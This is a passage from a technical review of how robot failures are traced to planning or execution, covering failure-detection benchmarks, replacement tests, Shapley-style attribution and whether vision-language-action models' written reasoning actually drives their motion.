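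The result is "loss" if a mug falls well away from the gripper, but "stable" if it slips by a centimetre and stays under the fingers. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the measure captures only coarse trends. They also note that selecting moments by movement can miss failures that are brief or involve little motion, and that KITE's list of spatial relations lacks "inside" and "on top of".

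The comparison of the systems covered three of RoboFAC's questions: whether the run failed, what type of failure it was, and where it happened. Both KITE and RoboFAC-7B use Qwen2.5-VL-7B as their base model.

| Model | Simulated: failed? | Type | Where | Real: failed? | Type | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 21% | 71% | 96% | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 26% | 22% | 83% | 38% | 72% |
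| KITE with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88% | 44% | 55% | 84% | 43% | 74% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 91% | 63% | 94% | 80% | 56% | 71% |
| KITE with a trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93% | 69% | 92% | 89% | 58% | 77% |

In simulation, better evidence alone improved the general-purpose model considerably. On the real recordings, KITE added only one to five points.

RoboFAC-7B scored 91% on detecting failure in simulated runs and 80% in real ones. However, about 89% of RoboFAC's simulated runs and 80% of its real ones are failures. If each run has one question about whether it failed and the test questions have the same mix, a model that always answered "failed" would score about as well. The questions about the type and location of the failure are more informative because no single answer dominates them in the same way.

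### Do manufactured failures resemble real ones?

Pacaud and colleagues compared their manufactured failures with those of a working policy. They ran 3D-LOTUS++ on 92 RLBench tasks and classified three failed episodes from each by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their own data, which supports their choice of categories. But the policy ran in the same simulator that supplied most of the training examples, so the comparison doesn't cover real cameras, lighting or friction. It also leaves out differences within a category. For example, imprecise grasps could account for a third of failures in two datasets even if the gripper missed by 10 cm in one and 5 mm in the other.

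Some of the manufactured examples also have features that real failures lack. In the "no progress" examples, the final image is an exact copy of the first. Guardian catches 96% of these, its best result on execution failures, but it could do so by detecting that the images are identical. A robot that pulls at a drawer and fails to open it rarely returns its arm to exactly the same position.

These differences would matter less if models trained on manufactured failures also did well on real robots. Pacaud and colleagues tested this by training the same model on different parts of their data. The table gives accuracy, averaged over planning and execution where a test covers both.

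| Training data | RLBench | BridgeDataV2 | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 69% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 82% | 70% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real recordings only | 65% | 86% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 85% | 88% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on simulated failures improved accuracy by 17 points on new tasks in the same simulator. Outside that simulator it helped little, and on RoboVQA it lowered the score by nine points. Training only on real recordings also lowered the score on UR5-Fail, by five points, so the difference between simulated and real images may not fully explain these results. A model trained on one source seems to learn features specific to that source, whether the images are real or simulated. Combining the sources worked much better, but some of that gain may come from having more data, since accuracy also rose with the size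 of the training set.

RoboFAC, which was trained only on simulated videos, shows a similar pattern. In the first version of the paper, RoboFAC-7B led GPT-4o by 21 to 39 points in the four groups of simulated tasks, but by only three points on the real arm. In Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' comparison, it identified when 71% of real failures happened, no better than the untrained Qwen model. Its training did carry over to naming the type of failure, where it scored 56% against Qwen's 38%.

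Pacaud and colleagues also report RoboFAC-7B's scores on their own tests, which were as low as 2% on UR5-Fail's plans, but I would give this evidence less weight.

A model that always gave the same answer would get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. The 2% score probably means that RoboFAC-7B, which was trained to answer other questions about videos, did not reply in the expected form.

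The execution half of UR5-Fail is the closest available test of the assumption, because an autonomous policy produced those failures on a real arm. Guardian scored 77% there, the same as GPT-4o, which had no training on manufactured failures. Guardian had led GPT-4o by six points on RoboFail's staged execution failures.

Training on manufactured failures still improved other models' accuracy on these natural ones. After training on GuardianFail-36k, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a model for reasoning about physical scenes, rose from 59% to 65% on UR5-Fail's execution questions. I-Fail-Sense-3B, an earlier failure detector, rose from 47% to 55%. On the planning questions, where the test failures were made by the same method as the training data, the two models gained 16 and 14 points. The matching method may not be the only reason for these larger gains, because planning and execution are different problems.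 But the smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much such training would help on a new robot.

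## How a diagnosis can be shown to be correct

The tests in the last section scored a model's diagnosis against a label. Researchers know the label when they cause a failure deliberately, because they chose what to break. But when a robot fails on its own, someone has to infer the label from the record, so the label is itself a diagnosis that could be wrong.

Attributing a failure to the plan or to a skill is a causal claim. It means that the task would have succeeded if that component had been correct and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that hypothetical run, so the claim needs other evidence. Researchers have used overall success rates, rules for reading the record of a run, and reruns in which they correct one component and leave the rest unchanged.

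### What success rates reveal about the planner

A robot whose skills usually work can still fail most of its tasks, even if its plans are faultless. If each skill succeeds 80% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of completing seven steps in a row is

$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21$$

A robot's skills can pass four tests out of five while whole tasks fail four times out of five, even if the planner makes no errors. An engineer therefore can't conclude from these figures alone that the planner is at fault.

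Retries change the result considerably. If the robot detects every failed step and can retry it once under the same conditions, each step succeeds with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$, and all seven succeed about 75% of the time. If it detects only 76% of failed steps, Guardian's detection rate for failed subtasks, each step succeeds about 92% of the time and the whole task about 56%. Real retries probably help less, since a robot that spills the coffee may have none left to pour.

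*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* includes a similar calculation for a simulated household robot. A language-model planner gives short instructions to one VLA, which handles both driving and manipulation. The VLA succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that need a single skill. The researchers then ran the whole system five times on each of 20 tasks, which have between two and 15 subtasks. If $H_i$ is the number of subtasks in task $i$, compounding alone would give an average success rate of

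$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} 0.8^{H_i} = 41.0\%$$

The robot succeeded in only 19 of the 100 runs, even though it could retry steps. Compounding an 80% success rate across the steps doesn't account for this result, because that calculation ignores retries.

The missing 22 points don't have to come from planning, though. A success rate of about 64% per subtask would also give 19% overall, and a skill may well do worse in a long task than when tested alone, because the robot has to start it from wherever the previous step left off.

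### The earliest error that the robot did not fix

Reviewers diagnosed the 81 failed runs using the videos, the planner's history and the simulator's record of the robot and objects. They marked each point where a subtask did not have its expected result, or where the planner chose a wrong target or skipped a required subtask. They then checked the next three replanning attempts, each consisting of a new decision by the planner, an action and a new observation. If the robot completed the affected subtask within those attempts, they dropped the error from the list. They attributed the run's failure to the earliest remaining error that prevented completion.

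The limit of three attempts matters less because the reviewers also dropped any error that the robot corrected later in the run, so they wouldn't blame a grasp that worked on the fifth attempt. This could lead them to blame the wrong step if the robot has limited time. Five attempts at a grasp might leave too little time for the last step, and the reviewers would then blame whatever was unfinished rather than the grasp.

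| Earliest unrecovered error | Runs | Share of the 81 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | 17 | 21.0% |
| Navigation and base positioning | 21 | 25.9% |
| Local manipulation | 43 | 53.1% |

The middle category, which includes 11 runs with an ineffective approach or a badly placed base, doesn't belong wholly to planning or to execution. As with the robot that stopped two metres from the mug, the label for these runs depends on what the driving skill was supposed to achieve. Relabelling the 11 runs as planning failures would raise planning's share from 21.0% to 34.6%.

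Three reviewers independently sorted a random sample of 30 failed runs into the three categories and agreed unanimously on 26, giving a high Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. In a second test, which used 11 finer categories and also included runs from improved versions of the robot, reviewers agreed on 24 of 30 runs and kappa was 0.79. They did not know which version they were judging in this test, so they could not have favoured the improved ones.

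High agreement shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the rule finds the cause, because three people with the same instructions and the same record could all choose the wrong stage. The labels also began as suggestions from Codex, a coding agent that the researchers ran three times on every failed run. Reviewers then checked the failure points it proposed. Seeing the same suggestion can make reviewers more likely to agree, and the researchers don't report whether the reviewers in the first agreement test had already seen the suggestions for those 30 runs.

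The reviewers could also use the simulator's record of every object's exact position to check whether a cup had moved with the gripper. The robot had no access to this record, and nobody has one in a real kitchen. With camera images alone, reviewers would probably agree less often, especially about small misses and slips.

The researchers obtained stronger evidence by adding aids for planning, base position and gripper position, one after another, and repeating the same 100 runs from the same starting conditions each time. The base-position aid turned 15 failures into successes. Of these, 11 had been labelled as navigation or base-position failures, four as manipulation failures, and none as planning failures, which is roughly what one would expect if the labels were mostly right. However, some of the changes may be due to chance, since four other runs went from success to failure when the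 same aid was added.

Blaming a failure on the earliest error can also hide a later one. With all the aids in place, six of the 17 runs first labelled as planning failures still failed, but in manipulation. The original labels may still have correctly identified the first obstacle in those runs.

### The first output that the next stage cannot use

*NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for a robot arm that plans with generated video. A vision-language model (VLM) proposes the next action, and a video generator produces several clips of a human hand performing it. The VLM picks the most plausible clip. Other programs then estimate depth, track the object or the hand in three dimensions, and turn the movement into a path for the gripper.

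When an action fails, the researchers go through the stored outputs in order and attribute the failure to the first stage whose output the next stage could not reliably use. For example, if a distorted depth estimate leads the tracker to produce a useless path, they attribute the failure to depth estimation. Across 30 trials of three tasks, object tracking had the highest failure rate, at 20.0%, followed by depth estimation at 12.9%. Choosing the clip and checking the result of the action each had a failure rate of 1.2%.

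These rates can't be compared directly with the shares in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*. Most of the rates fit a total of 85 actions, which would mean about 36 failures, including 17 in tracking and 11 in depth. Yet the robot completed 23 of its 30 trials. It often had a fallback, such as following the generated hand when it could not track the object. Reviewers using the first-error rule would not have counted a tracking failure that the robot overcame.

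Tracing a failure to the first unusable output suits a chain of measurements, in which one bad number can ruin the next calculation, but it is less suited to plans. If a user asks for their glasses, meaning eyeglasses, and the planner writes a step for fetching a drinking glass, every later stage can use that step. A reviewer following this rule would therefore find nothing wrong with the planner.

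The results also depend on what counts as an output. Fu and colleagues count video generation as having failed only if every clip in a batch is physically infeasible, and they found no such failures in the 30 trials. In a separate assembly test with unusually shaped parts, only 17 of 64 clips were feasible in one layout and 16 of 40 in another. A generator this unreliable would still have a failure rate of zero if every batch included at least one feasible clip.

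### How well people can identify an error

Both rules depend on people recognising what went wrong. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for models that reason about robot tasks, measures how well people and 18 models can do this. Its questions on failure are multiple choice, and the score is the percentage answered correctly.

| | Planning errors | Execution errors |
|---|---|---|
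| People | 80.67% | 47.30% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 80.74% | 25.17% |
| RoboBrain-2.5-4B | 46.53% | 43.71% |
| GPT-5.4, without the images | 32.64% | 11.92% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest model score on planning errors, 80.74%, which was about as good as people's, but it did much worse on execution errors. RoboBrain-2.5-4B, a small model trained for robot tasks, had the highest model score on execution errors, 43.71%, and its scores on the two kinds of error were much closer together. Its execution score matches 66 correct answers out of 151, which is consistent with a true accuracy between about 36% and 52%, so it may be no worse than people at questions about execution errors.

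The scores don't measure how well someone can trace a failure to planning or execution, because the questions about each stage form separate sets. The execution questions also require fine distinctions between errors, such as whether the gripper was in the wrong position or at the wrong angle, so someone could recognize that a skill had failed but choose the wrong description of the error.

People may have scored low on execution errors partly because the cases were hard. Luo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to distinctions that require expert knowledge. They also removed any question that every model answered correctly, which would have made the test harder. Missing sensor data could also have lowered the score. A gripper that closes too weakly can look the same on camera as one that closes slightly off-centre, but motor readings might distinguish them.

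A third possibility is that some of the labels are ambiguous. A gripper that arrives at the wrong angle may also be in the wrong position, but a multiple-choice question allows only one answer. Luo and colleagues report that less than 4% disagreement remained among annotators on a validation subset, and that they reviewed the questions that every model got wrong. These checks make careless labelling less likely. But annotators who work together may share conventions that the people taking the test did not know, such as always choosing the position error when both are present.

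Part of the 33-point gap probably comes from how the researchers made the two sets. They created the planning errors by altering correct plans, for example by removing a step, and checked by hand that each error was identifiable. The execution failures came from real runs of learned policies, and experts labelled them afterwards. The planning questions were therefore easier for people, whether or not planning errors are easier to identify in general. GPT-5.4's scores without images suggest that the wording of the planning questions also contained more clues to the answers than that of the execution questions.

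Further tests could separate these explanations. If people scored much higher when they also had the motor readings, missing data would be the main problem. If most of those who disagreed with a label chose the same alternative, the label itself might be wrong. Until someone runs these tests, 47.30% is a poor guide to the best score an automatic system could achieve, since a program with access to motor readings might do better than a person watching the pictures.

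### Running the task again with one part corrected

A replacement test checks the causal claim more directly. The tester replaces one component's output with a correct one and reruns the failed task to see whether it succeeds.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automate these tests for agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes. An agent fails if it stops too far from its target or takes too many steps. The researchers' program, CanTest, treats the agent as four components and obtains a reference output for each:

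| Component | What it does | Reference output |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Identifies objects in view | Labels and positions from an image-annotation model |
| Memory | Recalls what the agent has passed | The reference labels from earlier on the route |
| Planning | Chooses a route | A near-optimal route from a program that has the full map |
| Decision | Chooses the next move | The next move in the agent's own plan |

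The decision component is the closest to execution, since it is supposed to follow the plan. But its errors are wrong choices, such as turning right when the plan is to turn left, rather than physical failures like a slipping grasp.

CanTest diagnoses a failed run as follows:

1. It compares each component's output with the reference at every time step and lists the errors.
2. For each error, it goes back to that moment, replaces that one output and lets the agent continue from there.
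3. If the agent now reaches the target, CanTest records the error as one that led to the failure.
4. It attributes the failure to the earliest error recorded in this way.

In symbols, let $\tau$ be the failed run and $\tau^{(C,t)}$ the run that results from correcting component $C$ at time $t$. If $R$ gives the outcome of a run, the errors that led to the failure are

$$E(\tau) = \{(C,t) : R(\tau^{(C,t)}) = \text{success}\}$$

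and CanTest blames the member of $E(\tau)$ with the smallest $t$.

The reruns improve on choosing the earliest error. An agent might misidentify a chair as it walks past, with no effect on its route. Correcting that mistake would not bring the agent to its target, so CanTest would not identify the mistake as the cause of the failure.

Chen and colleagues tested three agents. In one of them, ApexNav, CanTest traced about 72 failures to perception, 66 to memory, 53 to planning and 60 to decisions. These figures don't show how often each component would fail in ordinary use, because CanTest rewrites the directions to provoke failures and gives more weight to components in which it has found few failures.

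For each component, the researchers also took the failures that CanTest had attributed to it, replaced its faulty output with the reference output, and counted how often the agent then succeeded. Success rates ranged from 81.30% for memory in ApexNav to 96.69% for decisions in another agent, Mem2Ego, and were between 86% and 90% for planning. Chen and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the reference outputs are accurate.

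However, CanTest attributes a failure to an error only after correcting that error leads to success. Repeating the same correction under the same conditions should therefore succeed every time. One possible reason for the lower rates is that the agents don't behave identically each time.

Randomness of that kind would also produce false attributions. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of succeeding on any rerun, whether or not the correction is relevant. If a failed run contains ten irrelevant errors, the chance that at least one of the ten corrections appears to fix it is

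$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

To check a diagnosis, a tester could rerun the task several times with the diagnosed fault corrected and several times with it uncorrected, and compare the success rates.

Correcting one component can make a run succeed even when the error was in another component. Suppose an agent misreads a doorway and enters the wrong room. A program with the full map can supply a good route from there to the target, so replacing the plan would make the run succeed even though the plan was sensible given the information available. Choosing the earliest error as the diagnosis helps here, because the misreading came first, but only if correcting the misreading also leads to success.

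When several plans would be correct, a robot arm's success with a different plan doesn't show that the original was wrong. For example, if the gripper often drops a heavy pot, a plan that carries the water in a light jug might succeed every time, even if the original plan was also correct. To test whether the plan was at fault, the tester should correct only its mistakes and keep the rest, including the steps that are difficult for the robot.

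Some failures need more than one correction. In the case of the dropped mug that was dirty from the start, the robot needs both a better grip and a washing step. Neither change alone meets the success condition, so $E(\tau)$ would be empty and a tester using CanTest's definition could not attribute the failure to anything.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs expert reference outputs and that they have tried it only in simulation. Engineers can't return a real kitchen to its exact earlier state, but they can reset the scene as closely as possible and start again with a human-written plan, or have a person steer the arm through one step.

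When Fu and colleagues compared NovaPlan with other systems, they gave three of those systems a correct list of steps so that the results would depend on execution alone. One of the three, NovaFlow, still placed the fourth block on a tower in only 30% of trials. Since the steps were correct, better planning would not have prevented those failures.

Reruns take time, but a language model can try to predict their results from a log instead. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of software agents with a system called CHIEF. The paper defines the cause of a failure much as CanTest does, as the earliest error whose correction would make the task succeed, but CHIEF never carries out the correction. On a set of logs from hand-built teams, it identified the responsible agent in 77.59% of cases but the exact step in only 29.31%. A similar tool for robots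 might therefore identify the right component but the wrong moment in the recording.

CHIEF also has a rule for repeated failures that could be useful for robots. It attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps giving the same command despite error messages, and to the agent carrying out the commands if the planner tries sensible changes and the action still fails. Suppose a robot's planner sends the arm to an unreachable mug five times in a row. A reviewer using the first-error rule might blame the position of the base, but under CHIEF's rule the planner would be responsible for not trying anything else.

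### When both stages contribute

Engineers often want to know how much each stage contributes to failures over many runs. Replacement tests can help, but the answer may depend on which stage the engineers correct first. The following success rates are invented to show why:

| | Skills as built | Perfect skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner as built** | 40% | 60% |
| **Perfect plan** | 55% | 98% |

Correcting both the plan and the skills raises the robot's success rate from 40% to 98%, a gain of 58 points. If the engineers correct the plan first, success rises to 55%, so planning seems to account for 15 points and the skills for the other 43. If they correct the skills first, the skills seem to account for 20 points and planning for 38. Whether planning looks like the smaller or the larger problem therefore depends on which stage they correct first, even though the robot and its tasks are the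 same.

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over both:

$$\text{planning} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(55-40) + (98-60)\big] = 26.5$$

$$\text{skills} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(60-40) + (98-55)\big] = 31.5$$

The two shares add up to 58 points. This average is called the Shapley value, and economists use it to divide the gains from cooperation. Here, the separate corrections add 15 and 20 points, which leaves 23 points that appear only when both stages are correct. The average splits those 23 points evenly between the stages. This is fair in that it treats the stages alike, but nothing about the robot requires it.

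The averaged shares also don't predict what one repair would achieve. An engineer who could perfect only the plan would gain 15 points, not the plan's averaged share of 26.5. And the shares leave out the last 2% of runs, which fail even with a perfect plan and perfect skills, perhaps because a person moved the mug.

Results from real systems show the same kind of dependence. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, the four aids together raised success by 28 points. Removing them one at a time from the finished system lowered success by 8, 6, 12 and 7 points, which add up to 33. The five-point difference is small for 100 runs, so chance could explain some of it.

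Fu and colleagues found a larger effect when they disabled parts of NovaPlan, which completed 76.7% of trials with everything working. Success fell by about 33 points when the robot reused old videos instead of generating new ones from the current scene, by 30 points without hand tracking, and by about 27 without recovery from failed actions. These losses add up to 90 points, more than the full system's success rate, so many trials must have needed more than one of these parts.

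The invented example also gives a range for how many runs need both corrections. Suppose the table describes 100 runs and a correction never makes a successful run fail. A perfect plan saves 15 runs, and perfect skills save 20. If those are all different runs, one correction is enough for 35 of the 58, and the other 23 need both. If perfect skills also save all 15 runs that a perfect plan saves, one correction is enough for only 20, and 38 need both.

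The four success rates are the same in either case, so they can't show how many runs were planning failures, execution failures or both. To find out, engineers would have to repeat the same runs under all four conditions and record which corrections saved each one. They would also need to repeat each run several times, because the assumption that corrections never do harm may be wrong. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, 19 runs succeeded at first, but two of them failed once the researchers had added all four aids.

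## Robot policies that have no separate plan

A replacement test requires a component whose output the tester can replace, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) that receives the whole instruction may have no planner. If someone asks a robot running such a model for a mug and its gripper closes on a bowl, the tester has no list of steps to check to find out whether the robot chose the wrong object or aimed badly at the right one.

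### Three designs and the evidence each provides

Some robots keep a separate planner and use the VLA as a skill. The household robot in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* worked this way, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that makes the decisions and calls a VLA as one of its tools. The earlier definitions still apply to this design. If the planner's step was "pick up the mug" and the robot picks up a bowl, that is an execution failure, whatever happened inside the VLA.

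Other VLAs write a subtask or some reasoning before they act. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one to write the whole plan, the completed steps, and the next step. An engineer can compare this text with the instruction and the scene, but the same model produces both the text and the motion.

The remaining design writes nothing. At time $t$, it samples an action $a_t$ from

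$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes and $\ell$ is the instruction. An engineer has only the instruction, the observations and the motion to go on. Treating the whole model as one skill would help no more than the single "serve coffee" skill did.

A VLA that writes text $r$ works in two steps:

$$r \sim \pi(r \mid o_t, r_{\text{last}}, \ell), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid o_t, r, \ell)$$

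Here $r_{\text{last}}$ is the text from the previous round. The second step receives the images and the instruction again, so the model can learn to choose actions from them and make little use of $r$.

### Sorting failures by behaviour on the SO-101 arm

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) try to keep a version of the distinction between plan and execution by classifying what the robot visibly did. They tested three VLAs (SmolVLA, Wall-X and $\pi_{0.5}$) and ACT, an imitation-learning policy without vision-language pretraining, on the SO-101, a cheap tabletop arm with imprecise motors and some play in its joints. They trained the policies on 100 demonstrations per task, in which a person steered the arm. Each policy then had 20 attempts at each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box, and putting a pen in a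 holder.

The study uses four failure labels. "Grasp instability" means the robot did not get or keep hold of an object, and "repetition loop" means it repeated movements without progress. "State mismatch" means it carried on as if the scene were different, for example trying to carry an object after a failed grasp. "Precision misalignment" means its positioning was inaccurate but the rest of the task went correctly.

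Yu and Qiu count state mismatch as a semantic failure. Their execution figure is the average of the rates for grasp instability and repetition loops. They leave precision misalignment out of both the semantic and execution groups.

| Policy | Successes (of 80) | Semantic, share of failures | Execution, share of failures | Precision, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 98% | 93% | 15% |
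| SmolVLA | 26 | 70% | 94% | 7% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 62% | 100% | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 45 | 46% | 91% | 14% |

The paper concludes that unstable execution is the main source of failure for every policy. The table supports this for the three VLAs but not for ACT, whose semantic failure rate is higher than its execution failure rate. However, the labels overlap too much to show which problem caused a failure. The paper states that each failed trial gets a single main label, but ACT's four rates add up to 300%. In the snack-packing task, each of the 59 failed trials has the labels for grasp instability, repetition and state mismatch.

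Some of this overlap follows from the definitions. A robot that misses a grasp and then moves its empty gripper to the box has made an execution error and failed to detect it, so one slip produces both kinds of label. Repetition loops are also ambiguous. A policy may repeat a grasp because it cannot close the robot's fingers properly or because it never tries anything else. CHIEF, the diagnostic system for software agents, would attribute the second case to the planner.

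None of the four definitions covers choosing the wrong object, even though the colour-sorting task was meant to test grounding. The policies succeeded in only three of 80 attempts at the task. Wall-X failed all 20 of its attempts, and all 20 were labelled for both grasp instability and repetition, but these labels don't show how often it reached for the wrong block.

The recovery figures are easier to use because an engineer doesn't have to decide whether each failure began with a choice or a movement. $\pi_{0.5}$ recovered from eight of 26 intermediate failures, Wall-X from eight of 39, ACT from two of 31, and SmolVLA from one of 31. An engineer can conclude that $\pi_{0.5}$ recovers from a larger share of its failures than the others do.

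### Competent motion that does not match the instruction

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) look for a narrower kind of failure, which they call semantic misalignment. The robot does something sensible, but not what it was told to do. For example, it rotates a block to the right instead of the left.

The data come from successful demonstrations. Half of the examples keep the original instruction, and the other half have a different instruction from the same category of task. For example, a recording of a robot lifting a red block might come with "lift the blue block". A model can't detect these mismatches from a clumsy movement or an empty gripper. The simulated examples come from CALVIN, a benchmark with 34 manipulation tasks, and the real ones come from DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations.

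The detector is a VLM with three billion parameters. After training it on the mismatches, Grislain and colleagues added three small classifiers that read its internal layers. Each classifier has one vote and the VLM has two, so the VLM's answer stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it.

On CALVIN, the detector was right 90.6% of the time with one camera. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o, which did not have this training, scored 68% and 58%. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 203 examples, in which the detector accepted 100 of 106 matching pairs and rejected 84 of 97 mismatched pairs. On real recordings from DROID, the detector reached 74% after further training on real data, about the same as Qwen's 75%.

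Grislain and colleagues also followed AHA's procedure to make 400 failed runs, most with control errors such as dropped objects. Their detector flagged 89% of them, although it was trained only on mismatched instructions. They compare this with 70% for AHA, the same score that AHA's own paper reports on a different set of examples. The 400 runs also include no successes, so this test can't measure false alarms.

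I-FailSense catches both kinds of failure, which makes it more useful as an alarm but less useful for attribution. Its output is the same whether the robot drops a knife or neatly opens the wrong drawer. Even when a person can see that the robot opened the wrong drawer, the policy may have misread the instruction, ignored it, confused the two drawers, or learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. The detector can't learn these distinctions from its training examples, because the robot in them did nothing wrong and only the text changed.

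### Can a written subtask stand in for a plan?

If a VLA writes its next subtask, an engineer might treat that text as the plan. Text that is wrong for the instruction or the scene would indicate a planning failure, and correct text that the robot doesn't follow would indicate an execution failure. This method assumes that the text controls the motion.

Wu and colleagues give some evidence that the text is often reliable. On familiar tasks, their model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the actions. In one example, the text named a can of soup but the robot grasped the cream cheese. To fix this, they sampled ten possible action sequences, simulated the results, and had GPT-4o check the predicted outcomes against the text. The robot executed the first sequence that passed. This raised success on familiar tasks to between 94% and 97%, so the text was a good guide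 to what the robot should do, even though it did not reliably control the motion.

When the text is right and the motion is wrong, an engineer can reasonably start with how the model produces actions, even without knowing whether the text influences the motion. Knowing this matters more when both are wrong. Suppose the user wanted soup, but the text is "pick up the cream cheese" and the robot picks up the cream cheese. This looks like a planning failure, but if the text has no influence on the motion, the robot will still reach for the cream cheese after the text is corrected.

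Agreement between a model's text and its motion doesn't establish that the text influenced the motion. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a model could write consistent text while computing its action by another route. A replacement test on the text can check for this. For example, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in a driving model's reasoning should make the planned path turn right if the text influences it.

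Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, ran tests of this kind on DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short text before every ten actions of a simulated arm. They first compared stated intentions to grasp or release with the movement of the gripper's fingers. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in 76.1%. Some cases without movement may be harmless, since a robot that intends to grasp a pot may need several rounds of actions to reach it. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the stated intention was to release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

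Next, they replaced the text and ran the same 100 episodes each time:

| Text the policy received | Task success |
|---|---|
| Its own text | 86% |
| Correct text | 89% |
| Grasp state inverted ("holding" becomes "not holding") | 87% |
| Object identities altered | 87% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88% |
| Action inverted ("grasp" becomes "release") | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences from the policy's own text was statistically significant, although effects of up to about ten points remain possible. The edits changed the gripper commands in 19% to 27% of the affected rounds, but not in the direction the new text described.

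In a larger test of 1,509 episodes, Karnik and colleagues used another model to steer the wording as DeepThinkVLA wrote it. The share of correct claims about what the gripper was holding rose from 69% to 90%, as judged by a VLM, but task success barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. An engineer who blamed this policy's failures on its mistaken text would therefore have corrected the text without improving task success.

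Another experiment on the same model shows that the text it writes can affect its actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so the image alone doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. With the right instruction, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. When they changed the object names in the instruction and let the policy write its own text, success fell to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the text that the policy would have written for the right one, success rose to 59.3%, with gains on all ten tasks.

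The two results may be compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the policy could often find its target without the text. In Trinh and colleagues' test, the supplied text was the only input that named the right goal. Perhaps DeepThinkVLA uses its text to help choose a target when its other inputs don't make the target clear, but not to decide when to open or close the gripper. Even in Trinh and colleagues' test, the correct text recovered only about half of the lost success, so the wrong instruction may still have influenced the motion.

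The evidence for a link between text and actions is stronger in driving. Karnik and colleagues used the same steering method on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving VLA, and the share of correct texts rose from 76% to 90%. In 300 difficult simulated scenes, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. They changed only the text, so the improvement suggests that the text influenced the driving. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also found that reversing directions such as "left" and "right" in a navigation model's reasoning changed the decisions that followed.

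That influence isn't always reliable. Foutter and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text was an appropriate response to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its planned path was appropriate in 15.4%. Both were appropriate, and the path followed from the text, in only 4.6%. In one scene, the text described yielding to a cyclist, but the planned path steered without slowing down. The edited images were unlike the model's training data, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

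### Policies that barely use the instruction

Several experiments suggest that a VLA that writes nothing can succeed while making little use of its instruction, which might seem the nearest thing it has to a plan. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model with the instructions hidden and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. In a similar test on three task sets from LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* reports 92.3% success without instructions and 96.2% with them. The scenes usually made the task obvious, so the models could learn which motion went with which picture.

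*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that was supposed to put salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot made nearly the same movements. When they removed the salad dressing, it reached for the usual place and closed its gripper on air. A better grasping motion would not have helped in the second run, though a reviewer who saw only that run might call it a failed grasp.

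Other policies do respond to their instructions, though not always as intended. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that changing an instruction could make a robot switch to another task in its training data, even when that task didn't satisfy the new request. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that models may use language mainly as a label for a task, since an instruction usually stays the same while the robot's movements change. This could explain why a model can pick the right task but not follow directions about how to do it.

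Success on matched pictures and instructions can hide this problem. In *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite instructions produced clearly different movements when each came with its usual image. With the images replaced, the movements for the two instructions were no longer clearly distinct. The policy had seemed to follow language, but much of the information came from the picture.

### Finding the fault without a plan

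A recording and the instruction are enough to establish that a robot brought the wrong object or dropped the right one. They can also show that a VLA's written subtask didn't fit the scene. Explaining why these failures happened usually requires changing an input and running the task again.

| Claim about the failure | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The result did not match the instruction | The recording and the instruction |
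| The gripper took hold of the object and lost it | The recording, preferably with finger positions |
| The written subtask was wrong | The text, the instruction and an image of the scene |
| The policy made little use of the instruction | Reruns with a changed instruction |
| The wrong text caused the wrong motion | Reruns with only the text replaced |
| The policy was aiming at the wrong object | Reruns with that object in a different place |
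| The model had information about the right target but did not act on it | Internal states, and tests that change them |

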